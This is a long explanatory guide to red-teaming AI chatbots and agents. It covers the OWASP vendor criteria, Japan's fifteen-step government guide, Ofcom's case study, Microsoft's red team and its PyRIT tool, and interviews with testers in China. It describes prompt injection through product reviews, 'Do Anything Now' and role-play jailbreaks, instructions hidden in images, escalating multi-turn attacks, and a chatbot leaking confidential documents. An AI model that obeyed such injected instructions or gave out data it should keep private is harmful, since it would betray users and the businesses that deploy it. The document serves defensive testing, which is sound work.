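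Two of the OWASP AI Exchange's rules would make red-team reports much easier to rely on. The Exchange says testers should set the minimum coverage before they start, and report anything they did not test as a finding. They should also state how often each attack succeeded. A customer who read "no critical findings" could then see whether anyone had attacked a system's refund tool, for example, and how many times.

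OWASP has since followed up its 2025 guide with a *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which has a method in eight phases.

### What to demand from a vendor

Many companies will hire a firm or buy a tool to do their red-teaming. On 4 February 2026, OWASP (2026) published criteria for judging these firms and tools. OWASP classes chatbots and RAG applications as simple systems, and agents that use tools as advanced ones. A major aim of the criteria is to help buyers recognise vendors that test only for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

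Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes what buyers should look for according to the criteria.

| Ask for | Be wary of |
|---|---|
| Attacks that develop over several messages, repeated many times | A stock list of jailbreaks sold as original work |
| Tests designed for the buyer's system, with new findings | Claims of one-click testing or complete coverage |
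| Attacks on tools and actions | Tests that look only at what the model writes |
| Clear metrics, such as the rate of unsafe tool calls | A score with no explanation of how the vendor calculates severity |

Buyers should also expect human verification of every severe finding and logs detailed enough to replay an attack step by step. Without such logs, the shop's programmers could not be sure they had fixed the right thing. Contracts also need to cover data. Testers who break into the chatbot may see real addresses, so the shop should ask how long the vendor keeps them, who can read them and whether another AI company receives them.

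usd, a German penetration-testing firm, calls the criteria solid in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), but objects to the split between simple and advanced systems because a chatbot that looks simple may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. The shop's chatbot answers questions from documents like a simple system but can also pay refunds, so the shop should ask for the advanced tests.

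usd also thinks the criteria give too much prominence to automated tools, as one would expect from a firm that sells the work of human testers. Its other complaint is more serious. It says the criteria overlook the websites, apps and permissions around the AI, which OWASP's own 2025 guide covers under system evaluation. A buyer can fix this by writing all four parts of that guide into the contract.

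Security vendors help fund OWASP's work. OWASP says sponsors get no special say in how it runs the project, but it still has an interest in being useful to the industry. OWASP (2026) noted that larger companies had bought several former sponsors, including SPLX, and cited this as a sign of its influence on the market. SPLX's product is on the 2025 guide's list of tools. However, the warnings about stock jailbreaks and unexplained scores are bad for some vendors, which is a point in the criteria's favour.

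The criteria are not an accreditation scheme, so buyers have to check vendors' answers themselves. One cheap way to do this is to plant a known flaw in a test copy of the chatbot and see whether the vendor finds it.

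## Japan's government guide: fifteen steps from decision to follow-up

OWASP's guide is mostly about what to attack. A company also has to decide who does each job, in what order, and who reads the results. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), from the government's Japan AI Safety Institute, covers these decisions in much more detail. It divides a red-team exercise into fifteen steps, most of which end with a document or a decision.

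The Japan AI Safety Institute published the first version of the guide in September 2024, for systems built on language models. For version 1.10, in March 2025, it attacked a RAG system and published sample paperwork from the exercise. The institute promised further revisions, but its website still showed no newer version in August 2026. The guide's companion list of known attacks, *AIシステムに対する既知の攻撃と影響* (2026), reached a second edition in April 2026, so it is the better place for a red team to look for newer attacks. South Korea published a government guide in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026).

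### The people involved

The attack planner designs the attacks and usually carries them out. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants this person to understand attacks and defences, to behave ethically, and to be independent of the manager responsible for the system. At the online shop, a manager with a launch date to meet would be tempted to choose attacks the chatbot can resist.

That manager supplies diagrams and test accounts, helps work out how an attack would harm the business, and has to fix whatever the red team finds. Domain experts explain what could go wrong in their field. For a medical chatbot, they might be doctors, nurses, pharmacists or health lawyers. Senior management approves the exercise at the start and the improvement plan at the end.

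The sample final report in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025, in Japanese) lists 17 people. Six were on the project team, including three who managed the system. Eight were on the red team, including five attackers and two experts. The other three came from the security, IT and risk departments. The schedule covers four months, but the report does not record how many days anyone worked. Few online shops could spare 17 people, but one person could take on several of these roles, as long as the attack planner and the system's manager are different people.

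### The fifteen steps

Steps 1 to 5 are planning, steps 6 to 10 are the attacks, and steps 11 to 15 are reporting and improvement.

| Step | Who acts | What results |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide to run the exercise | The system's manager, or the security or IT department, proposes it; senior management decides | Approved proposal, with purpose, schedule, cost and team |
| 2. Secure budget and people | System's manager | Budget, staff, tools and any contract with outside testers |
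| 3. Plan | Red team | Red-teaming plan |
| 4. Prepare the test environment | Red team and system's manager | Accounts, access rights and logs; notice to everyone affected |
| 5. Agree the escalation route | Red team and system's manager | List of whom to tell, and rules for stopping |
| 6. Write risk scenarios | Attack planner, experts, system's manager, and security, IT and risk staff | Ranked list of risks |
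| 7. Write attack scenarios | Attack planner | Plan of attack for each chosen risk |
| 8. Attack | Attack planner | Attack procedures and their results |
| 9. Keep records | Red team | Logs and screenshots |
| 10. Clean up | Attack planner notifies the system's manager and the IT and security departments | Closed test accounts and restored defences |
| 11. Analyse | Attack planner, with help from the same people | Confirmed weaknesses and the conditions they depend on |
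| 12. Report the results | Attack planner; others check the facts | Results report |
| 13. Write the final report | System's manager | Final report, with business impact and risk ratings |
| 14. Plan improvements | System's manager; senior management approves | Improvement plan |
| 15. Follow up | System's manager; senior management reviews progress | Progress reports and, if necessary, a retest |

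The institute expects companies to adapt this list. A large system may need a separate exercise for each component, and a test after launch can focus on a single threat. The institute also recommends that the red team start analysing risks while the system is still being designed, because changes cost less then.

### Preparing the test

A company without enough skilled staff can hire an outside attack planner. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises a contract that covers the handling of confidential information and the security measures the testers must take, bans subcontracting, and allows audits where necessary. Without the ban, the testers could pass the shop's customer addresses to a firm the shop doesn't know. The institute also suggests a clause on liability for problems during the test, which would settle who pays if the testers crash the order system.

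The plan in step 3 sets out how much the testers will know beforehand. In white-box testing they know the system's internal design, and in black-box testing they know nothing about it. The shop can usually arrange only black-box tests of a rented model, but it can give testers full details of its own refund tool and document search. Testers must respect the developer's terms of use. If these limit queries, the shop may struggle to repeat each attack often enough to measure its success rate.

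Tests on the live chatbot are the most realistic, but they can slow the service for customers. If the chatbot learns from its conversations, the attacks may also make it worse, so the team should check beforehand whether it can restore the original version. Testing a separate copy avoids both problems, though the institute warns that the copy may behave differently from the live system.

Because attacks can flood security staff with alerts, the red team may ask them in step 4 to switch off some monitoring or ignore the alerts. But the results report in step 12 should state whether the system's operators noticed the successful attacks, and a company cannot learn this if it has told them to ignore the alerts. It would make sense to run at least a few attacks with the monitoring on and the staff unwarned.

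Step 5 covers much of what belongs in rules of engagement. The team agrees when to stop, how to repair any damage, and whom to tell about a flaw too urgent to wait for the report. The team also plans for a real attack during the exercise, which staff might otherwise mistake for part of the test.

### From a risk to an attack

A risk scenario describes what could go wrong, where in the system it could happen, and what damage it would do. An attack scenario describes how someone could make it happen. The institute separates the two because the red team's attackers know which attacks are possible, while other staff know what would hurt the business.

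In step 6, the attack planner first identifies a weak spot. Data scientists and security staff judge whether an attack on it could work and how far the damage would spread. The system's manager, the domain experts and the risk department then estimate the harm to the business and its users. At the shop, the attack planner might know that a product review can carry hidden instructions, but would need the risk department to estimate the harm from a leak of addresses.

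The institute wants the scenarios to cover harmful output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. A company decides how much each matters for its own system. In the institute's exercise, fairness was a low priority because only employees used the chatbot. Misinformation was a high priority, yet the red team did not check whether the chatbot's answers were true.

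In an annex, the Japan AI Safety Institute gives an example of how to rank the scenarios. The team scores feasibility and impact from 1 to 3 and adds them:

risk score = feasibility + impact

An attack gets 3 for feasibility if it needs no special knowledge and works with common tools, and 1 if it needs advanced expertise or special access. If the total is high (5 or 6), the company should fix the current system. If it is medium (3 or 4), the fix can wait until the company next replaces the system. A total of 2 requires no action. An attack that is hard to carry out but could shut down the whole business totals only 4, so the fix could wait.

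For each chosen risk, the attack planner looks for ways to get malicious input to the model, make the model produce something harmful, and get that output past any filters. The team then checks each attack for legal, ethical and social problems. In the UK, for example, making child sexual abuse material is a crime, and Ofcom warns that testers could face prosecution. If the team decides against running a high-risk attack, the institute still wants the report to mention it.

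In step 8, the testers first send the model a large number of known attack prompts, usually with automated tools. These tools count many failed attacks as successes, so a person has to check the apparent successes. The testers then adapt the attacks that worked to the company's system. Finally, they attack the whole system and adjust their approach based on its replies.

The institute's exercise shows the value of improvising. The red team sent about 10,000 prompts to the model alone, then ran 100 attack procedures against the whole system. It prepared 61 of these beforehand, modified or added 12 as it went, and devised 27 new ones. Of the seven that worked or may have worked, four were prepared, one was modified and two were new.

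The seven amounted to three weaknesses. The chatbot followed instructions that overrode its own, it revealed confidential documents, and it may have revealed its standing instructions. Only one of the new attacks exposed the third, so a team that kept to its prepared list would have missed it. The team did not always prove that an attack would do real damage, because its aim was to find possible weaknesses and improve the system.

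### A confidential file in the wrong place

The chatbot in the exercise answered employees' questions from a collection of internal documents. In one risk scenario, an administrator accidentally uploads a confidential file, and employees who should not see it can read it through the chatbot. The red team gave this scenario the highest possible total of 6, with 3 for feasibility, because a simple mistake could cause it, and 3 for impact, because confidential information would leak directly.

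The team planted a confidential file in the collection and tried to make the chatbot reveal it. Two of the prepared attacks worked. Both asked the chatbot to look for documents that seemed confidential, and neither required much technical skill. A third attack, written for a different scenario, also helped reveal which confidential documents the collection contained.

The team had planted the file, so the result shows that the chatbot would not catch an administrator's mistake, but not how often such mistakes happen. According to a note in the Japan AI Safety Institute's sample report, a real report need not mention such planted conditions. This seems like bad advice, because a manager who read only that the chatbot had revealed a confidential file might start investigating a leak that never happened.

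The final report suggests two kinds of fix. One is software that checks each new document, including scanned paper documents, for words marking it as confidential. The other is access control, so that the chatbot answers from a document only if the employee has permission to read it. Access control is the stronger fix because a search for markings will miss a confidential file that nobody marked. The report also has a space for changes to working procedures, but the only entry is another access check. An obvious addition would be to have a second person approve each upload.

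Access control also brings a new risk. The red team had considered a scenario in which mismatched permissions let employees use the chatbot to read documents they could not open themselves. It dropped the scenario because the system did not manage access rights. Once the company adds access control, the scenario becomes possible, so the retest should include it.

### Who writes the final report

The attack planner's results report, in step 12, records what the testers did, how the system replied, and why they counted an attack as successful. The system's manager can check it for errors. The manager then writes the final report, which adds the business impact and the risk ratings, and presents it to senior management "if necessary".

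This undermines the independence the institute wants. The manager secures the budget, hires any outside testers, checks their facts and rates the importance of their findings. An independent attack planner is much less useful if the manager can play down the results.

The sample report shows how this could happen. Before the test, the misplaced file had a risk score of 6. After the attacks succeeded, the final report scored the same risk at 4 (2 for feasibility and 2 for impact). This lowered its rating from high to medium, so the fix could wait until the company next replaced the system. The report concludes that nothing needs an emergency fix because the test found no high-risk weaknesses.

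The lower score may be reasonable because only employees could use the chatbot, but that was also true before the test. The report gives no reason for the change. It also rates prompt injection as difficult to carry out, although one of the successful attacks consisted of a few typed lines. The Japan AI Safety Institute presents the ratings only as an example, and companies can use their own method. Still, a company that copies this process should have the attack planner send the results report directly to senior management and require the final report to explain any changed rating.

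### Fixes and retests

In step 14, the manager turns the findings into an improvement plan and ranks the fixes by urgency and risk. The institute advises starting with emergency measures, then moving to temporary and finally permanent ones. If testers tricked the shop's chatbot into paying false refunds, the shop could switch off automatic refunds that day, then have staff approve refunds for a few weeks while it builds checks into the payment software.

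The fifteen steps don't include deciding whether to release the system, which is surprising because the institute recommends running the first red-teaming exercise before release.

The company dissolves the red team once senior management has approved the improvement plan. The manager is then responsible for step 15, which includes checking that the fixes work. The records from step 9 help with this check because they let someone repeat the original attacks. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests routing manual attacks through a proxy, a program that sits between the tester and the system and records everything the tester sends.

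Retrying an attack once after a fix is not enough to show that the fix works. If the attack worked one time in ten before the fix, 29 failed retries in a row would be fairly good evidence, because an unfixed system would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The institute tells testers to decide beforehand what counts as success and how many times to repeat each attack. But the sample final report includes no success rates, so its readers cannot tell how many retries they would need.

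The institute also recommends regular tests after launch, and names several events that should prompt a new one:

- new threats or unexpected problems
- changes in the outside world that alter the data the system handles
- new or modified security measures
- further training of the model
- changes to the system prompt, which contains the chatbot's standing instructions.

A shop that rents its model may not know when the developer has changed it, so it should ask for notice in the contract. The shop should also test again when it gives the chatbot new powers. In the institute's exercise, harmful commands in the chatbot's output were a small risk because no other software ran them, but the final report warns that later changes to the system could make this risk real. Similarly, if the shop raises its refund limit from £50 to £500, it should run the refund attacks again.

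### Ofcom's shorter guide

A small company may find fifteen steps too many. Ofcom's 2024 discussion paper describes only four phases, from planning to acting on the results. It lists fewer documents and responsibilities than the Japanese guide, but its fictional case study gives a much better idea of the work involved.

In the case study, a team tests a social media service's new chatbot for eating disorder content. Most of the service's users are children, and the chatbot produces both text and images. During planning, the team asks the model's developer about known weaknesses and invents typical users. One is a child who comes across such content by accident while asking about exercise or food. Another already has an eating disorder and searches for such content with code words.

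The team writes its first prompts by hand, then uses a language model to produce variations, for a total of 10,000. It evaluates the replies with classifiers, programs that sort content into categories. The team finds that the chatbot is more likely to produce distressing images than distressing text, and that asking it to play a role is an especially effective attack. The service's launch is delayed until filters are in place.

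Ofcom's 143 person-days break down as follows.

| Work | AI specialist | Eating disorder specialist | Technologists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble the team | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Set objectives and scope | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Develop scenarios | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Run the attacks | 5 | 0 | 50 | 55 |
| Analyse the results | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Draft the report | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 38 | 33 | 72 | 143 |

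At eight hours a day, this comes to 1,144 hours. Ofcom does not convert the time into money. The exercise needs at least four powerful graphics processors, but Ofcom leaves out their cost because it expects most services to have enough computing capacity already. It also leaves out the cost of fixes, which depends on what the testers find.

The estimate therefore includes no time for repairs or for checking them. Nobody in the case study repeats the attacks after adding the filters, although Ofcom recommends elsewhere that companies test again after such changes. A 2023 study that Ofcom cites shows why they should. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, found that chatbots from OpenAI and Google were still producing false stories at the same rate five months after both companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards.

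The eating disorder specialist spends no time on the attacks, so the people running them might not recognise a code word worth following up in a reply. The Japanese guide has a similar weakness, because it brings in domain experts for the risk scenarios and the final report but not for the attacks. Even a day or two of the specialist's time during the attacks would help.

The classifiers are another weak point. Ofcom found that one popular tool for detecting hate speech misidentified 87% of the real hate speech in a test set. People make mistakes too, and one of Ofcom's interviewees said reviewers often reach saturation after 20 hours. A company could let software judge most replies and have people check a random sample in short sessions.

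The Japanese guide leaves out the launch decision, but Ofcom tells companies to set a threshold above which they would consider a model unsafe, and to keep open the option of cancelling the launch.

The two bodies also disagree about secrecy. Ofcom wants companies to share their results and methods as widely as possible, so that users understand the risks and other testers can learn from the work, but the Japan AI Safety Institute wants strict controls on the report because attackers could use it. A company can largely satisfy both by publishing what it tested and how often the attacks succeeded, while giving the prompts that worked only to people who can fix the flaw. In Ofcom's case study, the service sends its report to the model's developer and to groups that support people with eating disorders.

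Neither guide is a standard, though ISO is planning a specification for red-teaming. Ofcom's paper is not formal guidance either, and its figures date from July 2024. Ofcom asked readers whether its estimate of 143 person-days matched real exercises, so companies should treat it as a rough starting point.

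## Microsoft's in-house red team

Microsoft keeps a permanent red team, whereas companies following the Japanese guide dissolve theirs once senior management has approved the fixes. In January 2025, Microsoft published *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a white paper with eight lessons and five case studies from the team's work.

### From security to wider harms

Microsoft says Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded the team in 2018, although CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) gives the year as 2019. Its first members were security specialists who attacked machine-learning systems much as they would any other software. In his SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, Siva Kumar recalls that this approach stopped working when the team got early access to GPT-4, before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The team's tools, procedures and list of known failures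 were suddenly useless, and it had to start again.

The red team used to imitate mostly hostile states and organised criminals. It now also has to imitate ordinary users who mean no harm, and what Siva Kumar calls a "teenager with a potty mouth", who has plenty of time but no technical skill.

Another group at Microsoft, led by Forough Poursabzi, was already studying whether generative AI could harm people without any attack. The two groups combined, according to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a July 2024 Microsoft article. The enlarged team added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, and its members speak 17 languages between them.

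Microsoft's red team is separate from the people who build the products. When it finds a problem, a measurement team works out how serious it is, and other groups then deal with it. This is better than the Japanese process, in which the manager responsible for the system rates the findings. But everyone involved still works for Microsoft, so the process is less independent from a customer's point of view than from a product manager's.

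Microsoft has a separate red team for conventional software. Pete Bryan, the AI team's technical lead, told CSO Online that agents are pushing the two teams to work more closely together, because an agent combines the risks of both kinds of system.

### What the team tests

By October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the breakdown since 2021: 45% were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins, and 15% copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. About three quarters of the work was therefore on things built with models. This partly answers the complaint by Majumdar and colleagues that red teams concentrate on models, though a team assigned an app can still spend most of its time prompting the model inside it.

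Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* records more than 100 red-teaming operations in 2025, 1.5 times as many as the year before.

Even so, the team tests only a small share of what Microsoft releases. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. If each operation still covers about 1.25 products, as in the white paper, 100 operations would cover about 125 products, or one in twenty. This is a rough estimate because the operations and reviews were counted over periods that only partly overlap. Microsoft told the OECD in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission that it uses the team before launch for its highest-risk systems. Other products depend on checks by the people who built them and on centrally run measurements.

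### How the team describes a finding

Findings from such different products are hard to compare unless testers write them up in the same way. Microsoft's team uses a five-part scheme that covers the system, actor, technique, weakness and impact. In one published case study, the team attacked an AI application that processes video.

| Part | What it records | The video application |
|---|---|---|
| System | What the team tested | An AI application that accepts and processes uploaded videos |
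| Actor | Who causes the problem, on purpose or not | A malicious user |
| Technique | How the actor does it | Uploading a specially made video file |
| Weakness | The fault that lets it work | An outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program |
| Impact | What harm could follow | Access to internal systems, and more privileges than the user should have |

The weakness here is called server-side request forgery. An attacker who cannot reach the company's internal network directly gets a server that can reach it to send the request instead. Microsoft's engineers updated FFmpeg and then isolated it from the network, so that another flaw of this kind would do less damage.

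This flaw had nothing to do with the AI model, so a team that only sent prompts would have missed it, but a penetration tester with no experience of chatbots might well have found it.

The scheme's most useful feature is that the actor doesn't have to be an attacker. In another case study, the team examined how chatbots respond to people in distress. The actor was someone asking for help, there was essentially no attack technique, and the weakness was a poor reply. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists attackers' methods, so it doesn't readily cover such a failure. The online shop would need a category for this kind of failure, because a customer might ask how to mend a heater and receive dangerous advice.

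The five parts leave out how often the problem occurs. A weakness that appears in one conversation in three could have the same entry as one that appears in one in 10,000. Microsoft's measurement team measures this separately. A company without such a team should add the number of attempts and the number of successes to the form.

### What the team learned, and how it knows

The white paper's first lesson is to understand what the system can do and where people will use it. Testers should begin with the harm they want to prevent and work back to the attacks that could cause it. An invented detail matters far more when a model summarises patients' records than when the same model helps someone write stories.

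A model's abilities also affect which attacks work on it. A model that cannot read a coded message, for example, cannot obey harmful instructions in it. Siva Kumar says the team has found larger models easier to jailbreak, because they are better at following instructions. Anthropic's 2022 study found the reverse among models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless. Siva Kumar gives no figures, so it is impossible to tell whether the difference comes from the models, the attacks or the ways of counting. Neither claim is a good enough reason for the shop to choose a model by size.

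The second lesson is that simple attacks often suffice. Researchers can calculate an adversarial suffix, a string of odd characters that makes a model ignore its safety training, but doing so directly requires access to the model's internal workings and a lot of computing power. Microsoft's team found an easier attack on a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers put the same kind of instruction on an image.

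Siva Kumar also told SC Media that his team had searched forums where people trade jailbreaks, including Reddit and Discord, and found no calculated suffixes. Popular jailbreaks were prompts like "Do Anything Now", which tells the model to play a character without rules. This is good evidence of what amateurs share, but much weaker evidence of what skilled attackers do, since they have no reason to post their best methods on Reddit. The balance between simple and sophisticated attacks may also be changing, since a Cisco executive told CSO Online that frontier models now find flaws in complex software that people had missed for years.

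The lesson is still mostly good news for the shop, because two employees could spend an afternoon typing obvious lies into the chatbot and planting crude instructions in product reviews. If any of these attacks work, the shop has no reason to pay for sophisticated ones yet.

The team also recommends automation because it can repeat prompts and send far more of them than people can. The white paper supports this mainly by describing the team's own tool, PyRIT. It does not compare how many serious flaws the team found with and without the tool, so it makes a stronger case that automation widens coverage than that it helps find serious flaws.

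The white paper gives three reasons not to fully automate red-teaming. A language model can recognise hate speech fairly well, but it takes a specialist to judge whether instructions for making a toxin would work. Testers need to know the culture in which people will use the product. And only a person can really tell whether a reply to someone in distress is kind or alarming.

Evidence on the cultural point is mixed. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. All three are widely written, though, and the result may not hold for languages with little text online. A model could also refuse requests in Dutch without having been tested on the things a Dutch user would find harmful.

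The last lesson, more an argument than a finding, is that the work is never finished. New abilities bring new harms. One case study, for example, tested whether a model could persuade people well enough to run a scam. Microsoft recommends repeated rounds of attacking, measuring and fixing, with the aim of making an attack cost more than it earns.

That is a sensible target for a £50 refund, because most thieves will give up if each one takes a full day of work. But if a thief can post the successful prompt on a forum, the next hundred thieves can use it without doing that work. Siva Kumar's survey of jailbreak forums shows how readily people copy. The shop therefore needs to limit total refunds as well as make the chatbot laborious to trick.

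### PyRIT, and what it leaves to people

PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) is free and open-source and has six main parts. A dataset supplies the prompts or the goals of the attack. Converters alter the prompts, for example by translating or encoding them. An attack strategy determines what to send, a target connects PyRIT to the system under test, a scorer evaluates the reply, and a memory stores everything.

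Suppose the shop wants to know whether the chatbot will approve a refund without an order number. A tester adds that goal to the dataset and chooses a strategy called Crescendo, which starts with harmless messages and escalates. A second language model writes the first message and bases each later one on the chatbot's replies. The scorer then checks whether the chatbot has agreed to the refund. PyRIT can repeat this overnight and keep a record of every conversation for the tester.

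The tester still has to decide which goals are worth attempting and what counts as success, which is harder than it sounds. In the Talk Python interview *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, the tool's makers recommend human scoring for new or ambiguous cases, because an automated judge that is right 80% of the time gives false confidence.

Suppose PyRIT makes 1,000 attempts and 20 succeed. A judge that is 80% accurate on both successes and failures will catch 16 of the 20, but will also flag 196 of the 980 failures. Only about one in 13 of the 212 flagged conversations is then a real success. Checking only those conversations would never reveal the four successes the judge missed, so someone should also read a sample of the conversations it passed.

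Microsoft's team tests by hand as well as with its tool, PyRIT. Siska, Bryan and colleagues (2024), who work at Microsoft, describe a six-week operation on the company's small Phi-3 models in which testers conducted some of the longer conversations by hand. They warn that the percentages from the operation are inflated and don't show how often ordinary users would meet harmful replies. Newer versions of PyRIT include an interface for testing by hand, called CoPyRIT, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT* website.

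Agents are harder to test. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found the tool useful for long conversations, scoring and repeated tests, but PyRIT does not by itself model an agent's permissions or the actions of its tools. At the shop, it could record the chatbot writing "your refund is on its way", but someone would have to check the payment records to see whether any money had moved. According to the evaluation, PyRIT also doesn't produce formal reports, so the shop would have to write its own from the logs.

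Companies that do not want to install PyRIT can use a version hosted by Microsoft. It scans a model or an application, scores the replies and calculates an attack success rate, according to Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* page. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) extended it to agents, in a public preview with more than 20 attack strategies. It is quick to set up, but the shop would still have to add its own refund rules, such as the £50 limit, because a general scan would not include them.

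### Advice to customers

Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* gives companies building on language models shorter and more practical advice than the white paper does. It focuses more on harmful content than on security breaches.

Microsoft suggests recruiting some testers who think like attackers and some ordinary users who did not help build the product. Each tester gets a type of harm to look for, and later perhaps a particular feature to test. Testers who swap assignments between rounds need time to learn their new ones.

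The first round should be open-ended. Testers write down anything that looks wrong, and the company turns their notes into a list of harms, with definitions and examples. In later rounds, testers work through the list and add to it. A company that starts with a list will mostly find what it already expected. For example, a shop might begin by worrying about rude replies and then discover that its chatbot invents delivery dates.

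Microsoft also wants companies to test both the underlying model and the finished application, with the safeguards off and then on. Suppose the shop plants the same 20 malicious reviews twice. If the chatbot follows the instructions in 12 of them without the shop's filter and 11 with it, the filter has almost no effect. Testing only with the filter on would have shown that the chatbot was vulnerable but not that the filter was ineffective, and the shop might have kept paying for it.

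As far as possible, testers should use the same interface as customers, because a test through the API can reach a different version of the model or bypass part of the application. Testers should report which route they used.

A shared spreadsheet is often enough for keeping records. Each entry has the date, the prompt, the output and, if available, an identifier for finding the exchange again. Testers can read each other's entries, which gives them ideas and prevents duplicate work. After each round, the organisers send a short report with the main problems, a link to the raw data and the plan for the next round.

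Microsoft insists that red-teaming does not replace measurement. A striking example proves that a harm can happen but is little evidence of how common it is. The company should therefore do a first round of red-teaming by hand and use the results to decide what to measure systematically.

The advice is to consider how much time each tester should spend, but it includes no suggested amount and no threshold for delaying a launch. Ofcom's case study is more helpful on testers' time, and Ofcom advises companies to set a threshold beforehand.

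### Outside help, and other changes in 2026

Microsoft decided that its in-house team was not enough, despite the team's languages and specialists, and announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) on 27 July 2026. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Microsoft argues that no single internal team can supply all the regional, linguistic and technical knowledge the work now requires.

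EXTRA has two parts. The first is a set of gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, which can spend the money on any safety research they choose. The second is a network of outside specialists who will take part in red-teaming directly. Microsoft was still building this network when it published its 2026 transparency report.

The gifts fund research, not tests of Microsoft's products. A research group at New York University received $25,000 for its existing work on the longer-term risks of language models, according to NYU (2026). If all 18 labs received the same, the total would be $450,000, slightly more than the price of two assessments at the top of Forrester's range. The list of universities doesn't show a customer who has independently tested the products. The specialist network could provide more direct evidence if its members are free to publish their findings.

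Microsoft already buys outside testing. Over the year covered by its 2026 report, it worked with ten firms on general AI risk work and red-teaming, and with eight specialist firms and government institutes on dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. In May 2026 it announced agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain. The US agreement includes work on more systematic and reproducible adversarial tests, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026).

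After an operation, a tool called RAMPART now turns the red team's findings into tests that developers can repeat whenever a system changes, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026*. A tool like this would give the shop its fixed set of attacks, but the shop would still need new ones.

In the same transparency report, Microsoft acknowledges that its researchers found serious problems with common red-teaming metrics and with AI judges, several of which Chouldechova and colleagues describe. Microsoft deserves credit for publishing this criticism while selling a product that reports an attack success rate.

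### Judging a team by its own account

Microsoft's team chose the five case studies from more than 80 operations, presumably because they were instructive. The white paper describes how the team works but does not report how many flaws the team found in total, how many Microsoft fixed, or how many turned up only after release, so readers cannot use it to judge how effective the team is.

There is no comparison group either. Microsoft could compare products that the team tested with products that it did not, perhaps by counting the flaws that outsiders later reported in each. But the team gets the riskiest products, which might have more reported flaws even if red-teaming had removed most of their original ones. A fair comparison would need tested and untested products of similar risk, and a company has good reasons not to leave half of its riskiest products untested for an experiment.

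Outsiders sometimes find flaws that the team missed or that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Siva Kumar wrote that his team had tested every flagship Copilot. In January 2025, the month of the white paper, Aim Labs reported the critical flaw it had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The flaw shows that red-team testing is a weak assurance of security, even from a team of this size. One such flaw is not enough to judge the team's work, because nobody outside Microsoft knows how many others it caught.

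Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed examples from across the industry and reached a similar view. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but think that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater". Microsoft avoids the worst of this by telling customers plainly that red-teaming does not replace measurement.

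The other difficulty is money. Few deployers could hire a neuroscientist and a bioweapons specialist, and most would have no use for them. Fox (2025), a Microsoft developer, writes in *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK* that most companies lack the resources and expertise to have people red-team every app, and offers automated scans as an alternative. The shop would do better to run the scans on everything and save its few human testers for anything that can pay out money or read customers' addresses.

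## What red teamers say about their own organisations

Microsoft chose what to tell the public about its red team, but testers who speak anonymously can be franker. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work close to those who do. Two said that the people in charge had wanted the defenders to win.

### Seventeen interviews in China

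The researchers found their first interviewees through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. All the interviewees had dealt with harmful content produced by AI. The researchers left out two people who tested AI in textile factories, because their work concerned faulty cloth rather than harm to users. Two early interviews helped refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average.

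| Role | People | Size of red team |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red teamer | 5 | 8 to 50 |
| Engineer who also red-teams | 3 | 4 to 30 |
| Outsourced red teamer | 2 | 6 for one; varies by project for the other |
| University researcher | 5 | 7 to 10, where given |
| Product manager | 1 | Not given |
| Outside expert on risk | 1 | 10 |

The interviewees' average age was 26, more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and only two were women. Ren and colleagues report several counts out of 15, apparently because they left out the first two interviews.

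### Late tests and lists of banned words

Eleven interviewees described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Serious problems are expensive to fix by then. For example, if a red team discovers a week before launch that an online shop's chatbot can order any refund, the shop has to rebuild the refund tool or postpone the launch.

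Some testers also had little say in what to look for. One was on a team of four testing a social media platform's bot that comments on users' posts. The team divided up a list of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond it. The outside expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion. The job was to write prompts and see whether the chatbot repeated any of them.

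China's controls on online speech probably make such lists more common there than elsewhere. A list has the advantage that anyone can check whether the team finished it, but the shop's chatbot could give a stranger a customer's address without using a banned word.

In several organisations the same people attacked the system and helped to defend it. One tester researched new threats, planned and ran the attacks, wrote the report and proposed the fixes. At a company with a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up, the team attacked the app and then worked out where and how to repair it. Ren and colleagues attribute this partly to limited resources. Combining the roles saves a small company a handover, but testers who must help with the repairs have a reason to prefer small problems.

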